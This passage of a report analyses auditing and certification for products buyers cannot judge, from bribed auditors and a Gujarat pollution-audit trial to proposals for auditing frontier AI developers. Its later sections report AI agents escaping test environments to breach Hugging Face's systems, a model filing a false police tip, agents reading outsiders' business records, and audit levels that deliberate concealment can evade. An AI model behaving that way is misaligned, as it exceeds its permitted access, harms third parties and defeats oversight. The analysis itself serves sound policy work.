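30 − F ≤ 9(F − 2)X,

where X is the chance of at least one exposure if it accepts them all.

| High clients, and low sellers offering bribes | Chance of exposure if the auditor takes every bribe (X) | Lowest fee that keeps the auditor honest |
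|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 10% | 16.7 |
| 5 of each | 41% | 8.0 |
| 25 of each | 93% | 5.0 |
| 50 of each | 99% | 4.8 |

A large auditor that sold passes would almost certainly be found out, so it can stay honest at a lower fee than a small one. But even the largest auditor needs a fee of 4.8 to stay honest, more than twice the 2 that an audit costs it. If rivals pushed the fee down to 2, the auditor would earn nothing from its licence, so any bribe would be worth taking. A small newcomer that undercut the large auditor's fee could not stay honest at that price, and buyers who understood this would not trust it.

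Raising the fee from 3 to 4.8 costs the 50 high sellers a total of 90. That money goes to the auditor as profit and uses no extra inspectors' time, so the larger fee is not all waste.

### What a monopoly auditor chooses to reveal

An auditor with no competitors may tell buyers little about quality, even if it never lies. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in some settings a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

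For example, take the four grades used earlier, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to buyers, in equal numbers and with no production costs. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth 40. A certifier that reports exact grades earns the most by charging 40, which only sellers of the top two grades will pay, so it collects 80 from every four sellers. If it instead gives the same certificate to anything worth at least 40, certified products sell at the average value of 70. All four sellers will then pay up to 30, so the certifier can collect 120. That is the entire value of the products above 40, and buyers learn almost nothing because every product has the same certificate.

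The certifier cannot go that far in the main example, because high sellers would leave at a price of 70. To keep them, it would have to turn away at least half of the low sellers.

Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the four-grade market, the seller of the best product keeps only 40 after paying the monopolist. If a rival certifier charged 20 to prove the product's exact grade, the seller would keep 80 and have a reason to switch. That switch would lower the average quality of the products left with the monopolist, which would give the seller of the next grade a reason to switch too.

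Competition seems to help in Lizzeri's analysis, where certifiers choose how much to disclose and rivals push them to disclose more. It seems to hurt in Strausz's, where certifiers must resist bribes and competition removes the profits that make refusing a bribe worthwhile.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can also reduce the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, which limits the bribes that sellers can offer. For example, if a certifier gave exact grades and a false grade could raise the price of the worst product from 40 to 100, that grade would be worth 60 to the seller. If the label showed only that a product was in the top half, labelled products would sell for 90 and others for 50, so a false label would be worth 40.

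### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

Auditors were presumably leaving out some of the measurements, despite rules that looked strict. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants, barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors that filed false reports.

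Duflo, Greenstone and their co-authors Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for two years of audits on new terms:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The trial called these visits back-checks.
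4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers visited some of the plants that had stayed on the old terms. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. A reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

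Across all the pollutants in the trial, the gap was smaller, at 29 percentage points instead of 52.

| Share of pollution readings | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Really above the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Above the limit but reported as within it | 29% | 5% |
| Implied false pass rate | 65% | 14% |

The last row divides the second by the first. It is a rough lower bound, because auditors' errors in the other direction partly cancel out the false passes. The difference matters for the earlier theory, in which no audit fee can produce honest labels by itself once the false pass rate exceeds a third. The old system was far above that limit and the new one well below it. (Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so nobody used the fee to keep dirty plants from applying.)

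Some audit firms worked under both the old and new terms at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms, so better auditors do not explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Under the new terms, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

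#### Effects on the plants

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants on the new terms than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when extreme readings are given less weight, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

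The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Honest reports changed plants' conduct where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its utilities, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

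#### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant on the new terms received the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. The trial does not show whether random assignment by itself, for example, would have been enough.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will still win work, whatever the back-checks find. An auditor assigned at random will skip measurements if the fee does not cover them.

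The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but other changes at the start of that year could have contributed. At plants on the old terms, where auditors had not expected any checks, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent back-check.

The researchers estimate that the reform costs 1,300 dollars per plant and brings benefits of 7,300 dollars. They call these figures far from definitive because they depend on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the back-checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

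### Checking the auditor's work

The Gujarat engineers checked a fixed share of readings chosen at random. A checker could instead look into the audits it judges suspicious.

American audit firms used to review one another's work. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, took over inspecting the audits of listed companies. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares simplified models of the two systems. In the first, a peer reviewer has private information about whether an audit has failed but decides case by case how hard to check. In the second, an inspector lacks that information but can commit to a level of checking before the auditor starts work.

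In the model, an auditor examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good projects always receive a clean report, and bad ones do too unless the auditor works hard enough to find the problem. The checker can verify a clean report at a cost, and an auditor that missed a bad project pays a penalty. The auditor always reports what it finds, so the model covers laziness but not bribery.

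Gao and colleagues find that peer review is better only if the reviewer's private information is good enough. For example, suppose the penalty is 0.8 relative to the auditor's cost of effort, and the checker's possible loss is 0.8 relative to its cost of checking. By the model's formulas, a bad project gets past both of them this often:

- 54 per cent of the time if the checker decides case by case and has no private information
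- 42 per cent of the time if it commits to a level of checking in advance
- 14 per cent of the time if it decides case by case and already knows which audits have failed

The first two figures reflect the same problem as the authority that stops challenging labels, but here the auditor responds to weak checking by putting less effort into the audit. Private information can also help overcome this problem, since a reviewer with a strong suspicion has good reason to investigate. Commitment is relatively more attractive when verification is expensive or when auditors respond strongly to penalties.

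Someone checking the audit of a credence good will often have little information, which favours a fixed rate of checks. The model may also rate peer review too favourably. Firms that review one another have a reason to be lenient, and Gao and colleagues leave this for future work. They also cite studies suggesting that inspection burdens small audit firms most and pushes some of them out of the market for public clients, which would leave fewer auditors to choose from. The model does not include this effect.

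### Licensed private regulators for AI

For AI, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a system would cover. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each company could choose among the licensed regulators and switch between them. The regulator would write requirements, monitor the company and might also have the power to fine it.

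The main aim of Hadfield and Clark's proposal is to attract money and skill into methods of checking AI systems. They think that governments cannot develop these methods fast enough, and that developers should not set the goals of their own oversight. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on how well they protect the public, because any regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

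Their most detailed example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The government would require developers of the most capable models to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge whether each red-teaming company's methods justified high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make biological weapons. Over time, the experts might replace this general principle with more specific measures.

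Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and offer several replies:

- The government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies.
- Having several regulators gives it several sources of data and expertise.
- A regulator that loses business to a lax competitor has a reason to expose it.
- The government can restrict, suspend or revoke licences.

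The paper acknowledges that this system fails if the government does not pay for proper oversight. Its cautionary examples include the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. They also include the American aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

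Revoking licences has an effect only if the government can discover false passes. Accident rates can help it do so. But the absence of a biological attack is little evidence that a red-teaming company did its job, so in that case x depends on how well the experts can judge the work itself.

Having few clients also weakens an auditor's incentive to be honest. By the earlier arithmetic, an auditor with three equally valuable clients will pass a low-quality product to keep one of them unless the chance of exposure is at least one in three. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

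### Insurers as auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this kind of market would reward lenient regulators. He calls the private regulators independent verification organisations, the usual term in bills such as the federal FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813. Developers would typically choose and pay them, so he expects developers to look for the most lenient one, as securities issuers did with rating agencies before 2008. Shielding developers that pass from liability would make this worse, because they would then do only what was needed to earn the shield.

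Weil also doubts that licensing solves the problem. To catch lenient verifiers, a public body would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers. Hadfield and Clark partly concede this. They say the government would still need its own technical staff, though supervising a few regulators might take fewer people.

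Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed the laboratory when it began in 1894. He thinks manufacturers can pay for the tests today because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they demand serious testing. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never chose to use it.

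His alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and would pay for harm the developer caused. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models were safe.

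In the running example, suppose a low-quality product has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm of 200, for which the seller is liable, and a high-quality product causes none. An insurer that can tell them apart charges the low-quality seller at least 60 and the high-quality seller almost nothing. The premium then meets Spence's condition for an honest label. If insurers cannot tell the products apart, they must charge both sellers the same, and buyers cannot judge quality from the premium. Insurance gives the assessor a reason to be accurate, but it does not make a difficult assessment easier.

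#### Harms too large to insure

The incentive weakens when a possible loss exceeds what the insurer can pay. If the low product instead has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing harm of 60,000, the expected harm is still 60. An insurer with only 5,000 in capital expects to pay just 5. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests three further measures for them:

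- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.
- All frontier developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused. American law already does something similar for nuclear reactors.
- Courts would award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened.

He also expects ordinary insurance to reduce extreme risks indirectly, because the same precautions guard against ordinary and extreme risks. In his example, OpenAI's systems breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which he attributes to weakened safeguards and failed containment.

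#### Pricing and pace

Weil answers two further practical objections. The first is that nobody has the data to price AI risks. He replies that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had long records of losses. Insurers could charge more where the evidence was thin, which would reward developers that made their systems easier to assess. The second objection is that AI changes quickly. Weil suggests that policies could run for a year, cover the developer as a whole and require a new assessment after a major change, such as a large training run.

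These replies are plausible, but they rest on historical cases, none of which measures how much more accurate insurers are than auditors paid by the seller. Insurance also works only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to its cause, so, like a warranty, it could not keep organic labels honest.

### Paying AI auditors for accuracy

A less radical change is to keep auditors but alter how they earn their fees. Some common reforms would do little. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment up front. That would not help in the running example, where the seller already pays whatever the result and the auditor is tempted by next year's fee. Rotating auditors regularly removes that temptation, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because an auditor known to be lenient could always find another plant to audit.

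To apply the Gujarat terms to AI, a public body could assign auditors to developers and pay them from a levy on every developer. One difficulty is that an auditor may need months to understand a complicated client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such cases. Another is that assignment removes the developer's choice of auditor, which Hadfield and Clark rely on to make private regulators invest in better methods. A government could restore some competition by giving more work to auditors whose past results proved accurate.

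Bova and co-authors, who model AI auditing as an evolutionary process in which more profitable strategies spread, warn against paying auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour. Developers are likely to adjust their behaviour to how hard their auditor looks. A careful auditor's clients then behave safely, so the careful auditor has nothing to catch and earns less than a careless one.

Suppose a careful audit costs 2 more than a careless one. The careful auditor's clients are all safe, while the careless auditor's clients are all unsafe and the auditor catches a fifth of them. With a bounty of 50 for each unsafe client caught, the careless auditor earns 10 per audit on average and the careful one loses 2.

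Bova and co-authors recommend paying auditors for every audit unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is 10, the careful auditor now earns 8. The careless auditor misses unsafe behaviour in four clients out of five, and if the government discovers half of those misses, it earns 6. Careful auditing earns more as long as the government discovers more than a quarter of the misses.

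## Whether frontier AI is a product buyers cannot judge

The running example assumes that buyers cannot judge quality even after use but would pay more for it, that the seller knows the quality, that the label has a definite meaning, and that the quality stays the same after the sale. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them, fits some of these five premises better than others.

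Whether buyers can judge frontier AI also depends on which quality they are judging. Everyday usefulness includes speed, tone and how much rewriting a draft needs. Reliability is how often the model's answers are right. Safety against rare severe harm means the model is very unlikely to, for example, break into an outsider's computers or help someone make a biological weapon.

| Premise | Everyday usefulness | Reliability | Safety against rare severe harm |
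|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot judge it after use | False | Partly true | True |
| Buyers would pay more for it | True | True of buyers who understand the evidence | Doubtful, since much of the harm falls on others |
| The seller knows it | Mostly true | Partly true | Partly true at best |
| A label for it has a definite meaning | True for a named test | True for a named task | Not yet |
| It stays fixed after the sale | Often false | Often false | Often false |

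### What buyers learn from use

People can judge a model's everyday usefulness by trying it, but its reliability is harder to judge. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 participants an estimation task and advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped participants recognise bias in it but made their decisions worse, whereas revealing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions.

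Reliability is therefore close to an experience quality when the buyer eventually learns the right answer, and a credence quality when the buyer does not. A programmer soon finds out that code will not run, but a client whose lawyer used a model to review a contract may never find out that it missed a clause. Checking becomes harder when AI agents pass parts of a task to one another. In an example from *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, three agents that are each right 85 per cent of the time produce a correct final result only about 61 per cent of the time, and none reports a problem.

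Buyers learn almost nothing about the risk of rare, severe harm from using a model. Suppose a safe model never causes a disaster, while an unsafe one has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing one for any given customer. If a customer is initially 50 per cent confident that its model is safe, five years without a disaster should raise that confidence to only about 50.1 per cent.

Businesses supply much of the money in this market, and they can test how reliable a model is on their own work. A law firm, for example, can run a model on several hundred old contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed. This makes the model something like a search good, but a test of that size is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that large customers are unsure how to measure the risks of AI, and that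 some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity, like a warranty, gives no protection against losses that the customer never notices.

Small customers can benefit from large customers' tests if everyone buys the same model at the same price, but not if the developer sells small customers a different version.

### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. Each of 330 participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent. The researchers expected unaided participants to be right about 55 per cent of the time. A correct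 answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the poor ones, to represent systems that do well on a benchmark but fail in practice. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine poor systems and also saw a data-quality score, which was enough to identify the good one.

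The table compares participants who saw accuracy scores with those who saw only names. The percentages follow from the design.

| Poor systems among the ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

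The scores helped people who used AI avoid poor systems, but did not make people use AI more often. When six systems were poor, participants did better to rely on a high-scoring system than on their own judgement. When nine were poor, even a high-scoring system was right only about a third of the time. Participants should then have decided for themselves, but they still handed about a third of their decisions to AI.

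Fully informed participants made the opposite mistake and used AI too little. They could pick out a system that was right nine times in ten, but used AI for only 58 per cent of decisions, so each got about five fewer answers right over the 30 rounds than they could have. An honest label may therefore be worth less to a seller than its accuracy would justify, because some buyers will believe it and still not buy.

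Participants learned whether each decision was correct, so the systems were not strictly credence goods. But the pool of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could return to one that had worked well. Even with feedback, people overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved. The experiment had no sellers and a fixed price, so it could not show good sellers leaving the market. The poor systems were also unusually bad, because they were right less often than a coin toss would have been.

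### Whether buyers would pay for better quality

People will pay for some qualities of AI that they cannot check. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked respondents to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of personalised AI bid more for a privacy label than it was worth financially. The label guaranteed that there would be no leak, which few real labels can do.

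Buyers may pay more for a product without being able to recognise its quality. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in stock-forecasting experiments paid most for advice from algorithms, although it was no better than advice from experts or other participants. If buyers will pay extra for advice because it is labelled "algorithm", a seller has less reason to spend money on accuracy.

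*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models what happens when only some buyers can interpret evidence of quality. Two firms each choose whether to offer a low-quality or high-quality AI model. The high-quality model makes fewer errors but is slower, costs more to run and has a fixed development cost. Its developer can buy a certificate that is never wrong. Users who do not understand the certificate ignore it and choose by price, speed and which firm's software suits them. Spending more on certification increases the share of users who understand the certificate.

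This example holds that share fixed. Suppose the better model saves the average user 20 in errors, costs the firm an extra 4 per user to run and costs each user 2 in waiting time. A user's preference for one firm's software over the other's is worth up to 10. The economic model's formulas then give these limits on the development cost, per user in the whole market.

| Share of users who understand the certificate | Highest cost at which a firm will develop the better model alone | Highest cost at which society gains if one firm does |
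|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 9.7 |

If the development cost is between the two limits, both firms offer only the low-quality model, although users and firms together would gain if one of them offered the better one. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. At 30 per cent understanding, the average user perceives a benefit of 6, which just covers the extra running cost and delay, leaving nothing to pay for development.

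Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap to users' limited understanding. In this example, a smaller trap remains even when all users understand, because competition keeps the firm from charging for the full benefit. Large customers with their own testing teams raise the share of users who understand, which shrinks the trap but may not remove it.

Of the proposed remedies, standardised audits help more users understand quality. Liability makes the low-quality model more expensive to supply, so it works even if no user understands quality. In the example, if low quality exposed a firm to an extra 4 per user in expected claims, the limit at 30 per cent understanding would rise from 0 to 1.4. A ban on low-quality models would force both firms to pay for development, which would be better than having only low-quality models if development cost less than 7 per firm. Zhang and colleagues warn that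 such a ban may suit medical or legal uses but would remove cheap tools that are good enough for casual drafting.

They also suggest reducing liability for certified firms, and expect this combination to work better than either remedy alone. That result depends on the certificate never being wrong. As the running example showed, giving immunity to sellers that pass an imperfect audit can attract low-quality sellers to the audit.

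### When the harm falls on someone else

Demand for safety is weaker still when the buyer is not the person at risk. An OpenAI research model breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Hugging Face did not have to be a customer for that to happen. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. India's computer emergency team reported in October that AI agents that unnamed developers were testing had read real organisations' business records. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, none of those organisations noticed, and banning AI on their own computers would not have protected them.

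When most of the harm from a low-quality product falls on outsiders, even an accurate label may not lead sellers to choose high quality. In the running example, high-quality products are still worth 100 to buyers and cost 80 to supply, and low-quality products still cost 20. But suppose a low-quality product is now worth 94 to its buyer and does expected harm of 60 to other people. Even if a label lets every buyer see quality perfectly, a seller that chooses its quality earns 20 from each high-quality sale and 74 from each low-quality one. It therefore chooses low quality, although society gains 20 from each high-quality sale and only 14 from each low-quality one.

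An audit can make the label honest in this market, but it cannot make safety profitable, because buyers will pay only 6 more for safety. A legal charge of at least 54 on each low-quality product, or a ban on selling such products, would change the seller's choice. For harms of this kind, the case for checks therefore rests on law rather than customer demand.

Tomei and colleagues, who want markets to play a larger part in governing AI, acknowledge that the expected returns investors use to judge an AI project leave out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it.

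Some buyers pay to protect others. For example, some shoppers choose tuna from boats that spare dolphins. AI customers might also pay to protect others, but the privacy experiments measured only what people would pay to protect themselves. Business customers may also want safer models because they worry that a court will hold them responsible for what their AI agents do, but that demand would come from the law.

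### What developers know about their own models

In the running example, a low seller knows its quality is low. This is a reasonable assumption for everyday usefulness and, to a lesser extent, for reliability, because developers have usage records and test results that buyers lack. The agent incidents disclosed in 2026 make the assumption doubtful for severe harm.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case. The behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the breach, the company took about a week to realise that its own agent was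 responsible, according to Stimson's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026). Willison adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI could reply that none of this concerns a product it sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That claim comes from the company whose knowledge is in question, but if it is correct, buyers can learn less from the breach about the safety of the released product than about how closely OpenAI watches its own systems.

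Developers sometimes find problems before a sale. OpenAI, for example, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In the Indian cases, developers also discovered the intrusions and told the victims. But an outside laboratory, Transluce, reported apparent attempts by AI agents in May and June to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce thought the activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to them.

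Developers seem to know more than buyers or victims, but less than the signalling model assumes. This matters because an audit fee deters sellers of low-quality products only if they know that they are likely to fail. In the earlier example, the audit passed one low-quality product in ten, and a fee of 6 kept all of those sellers away. Suppose instead that sellers do not know their own product's quality, and that every product costs 20 to supply. Each seller then has a 55 per cent chance of passing, and a pass raises the product's price from 40 to about 94.5, so the audit is worth 30 to every seller. They all apply at any fee below 30, and one label in eleven is false.

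Unlike in the original model, the seller also learns from such an audit. A developer whose AI system fails can repair it before release. Fines also work differently. They cannot deter a false claim that the developer had no way of recognising as false, but a developer with warning signs, as OpenAI had, can respond to a possible fine by investigating them. If the law punishes only claims that a developer knew to be false, however, it would be safer for the developer not to investigate.

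### What the label would mean

The label "organic" refers to a list of permitted farming methods, but no such list defines "reliable" for an AI model, because a model may be good at summarising contracts and poor at arithmetic. *Beyond Provenance* (2026), which studies markets for the memory that personalised AI systems build up about users, concludes that no single scale can rank the quality of such memory. A useful certificate would have to name the buyer, the task and the AI model that will use the memory, which makes it more expensive than a certificate of origin. The paper adds that a monopoly certifier's incentive to simplify, which Lizzeri described, is especially damaging here because it would remove the details that make the certificate informative.

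Safety is harder to define. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, calls an AI system or organisation "benign" if it is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence in four things:

- The developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, enable someone else to cause one, or let thieves steal a model that could cause one.
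- Its statements about how it assesses and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology, and what it forbids, are complete and accurate.
- It does not plan to harm others, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for people to respond.

An auditor could check the statements about risk assessment and use much as it checks a farm's records. The other two statements are predictions, and Brundage leaves open how much doubt an observer should tolerate. He judged, before the 2024 American presidential election, that no pre-release testing of a model had come close to this standard. He also notes that the necessary evidence may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses.

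A seller can exploit a vague label without lying. If "safe" can mean either that a model refused most dangerous requests in a test or that it will not cause a disaster, a developer can prove the narrow claim and let buyers infer the broad one. An authority would then struggle to show that the label is false, so the detection rate in the running example would be low.

### Quality that changes after the sale

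An AI developer that provides its model over the internet can replace it overnight while keeping the same name and advertisement, whereas a carrot stays organic after the shop sells it. In the running example, this means that sellers can choose their quality instead of having it fixed. A seller could pass the audit with a high-quality product, then switch to a low-quality one and save 60 on each sale. No audit fee deters this, because the seller has already paid it. A government challenge can deter it, provided that the authority tests the version customers are using.

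*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes a remedy for AI agents that hire one another. Because free claims lead to pooling here too, the proposed "Trust Layer" would sit on top of existing communication systems between agents and add three things:

1. A detailed claim with evidence. For example, an agent might report that it summarises indemnity clauses correctly 91 per cent of the time on a named benchmark, with lower accuracy on long documents, and that the figure applies to one software version for 30 days.
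2. Tests. The customer can set a task whose answer it already knows, or rely on an outside tester that publishes a record others can reproduce.
3. A history of results. A change of model cancels the older evidence and requires new tests.

Let g be what an unreliable agent gains by passing as a reliable one. Suppose a credential costs a reliable agent c_H and an unreliable agent c more than that. Only reliable agents obtain the credential if

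c_H ≤ g < c_H + c.

This is Spence's condition in a form that is easier to meet. If g is 60, a credential that costs reliable agents 50 and unreliable ones 61 is enough, because both kinds of agent gain the same amount from it. In the running example, the label had to cost low sellers three times as much as high sellers, who could gain only 20 from it because their products cost more to supply. Here, the expense of making an agent reliable comes earlier, when its provider decides whether to invest. The provider will spend at most g − c_H, which is only 10 if the credential costs 50.

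The evidence for the remedy is a proof and a simulation. Simulated providers were right either 55 or 92 per cent of the time, depending on whether they invested in reliability. When claiming to be reliable cost nothing, nearly all of them soon stopped investing. When faking reliability cost one and a half times what it gained them, 58 per cent invested, and customers received work close to the 92 per cent standard. The simulation included no real AI systems, and the paper presents it only as an illustration of the proof.

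The remedy requires that agents keep the same identity and that someone can check the answers to their tasks. Contract summaries and computer code can often be checked, but safety against rare severe harm mostly cannot, because a customer cannot set a short test that an unsafe model will reliably fail. Where nobody can build such tests, the extra cost c may stay too low to separate good agents from bad ones, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

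## How accurate and how costly audits of frontier AI are

Whether an audit can support an honest safety label depends on how often it passes a bad product (β), how often it fails a good one (α) and what it costs the developer (F). Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for a complete audit of a frontier AI developer. In Gujarat, researchers could estimate false passes because engineers repeated the auditors' readings. AI audits have no equivalent check yet, so the evidence consists of known ways for audits to go wrong, measurements of a few individual tests and rough guesses about price.

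### What an audit examines

An evaluation measures some property of an AI model, such as how often it answers dangerous questions. An audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word, is a systematic examination of a developer's activities, records, technology and claims. The auditor checks whether the developer's statements are true and whether its systems and practices meet a relevant standard, and needs confidential information to do so. One evaluation may supply part of the evidence. A full audit would cover:

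- the developer's models, including unreleased ones and versions made for particular customers
- the safeguards around them, such as filters on requests and answers
- security, especially of the computing hardware and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- company practice, such as who approves a release and whether staff follow the written policy

An audit that covers only one part of a company's AI work can be accurate about that part but still give a wrong picture of the company as a whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it runs as an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without any safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's released products would not have covered the internal research model that breached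 Hugging Face.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have, and few looked at how a company managed its risks. Fortune (2026) reported in January that nobody was forcing developers to run safety tests or to report them to a particular standard.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The last column gives the paper's judgement in January 2026.

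| Level | Access | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Now |
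| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Months at least | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, staff ignoring policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Several years | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
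| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper judged the top two levels not yet feasible, and its dates for them assume large investments soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

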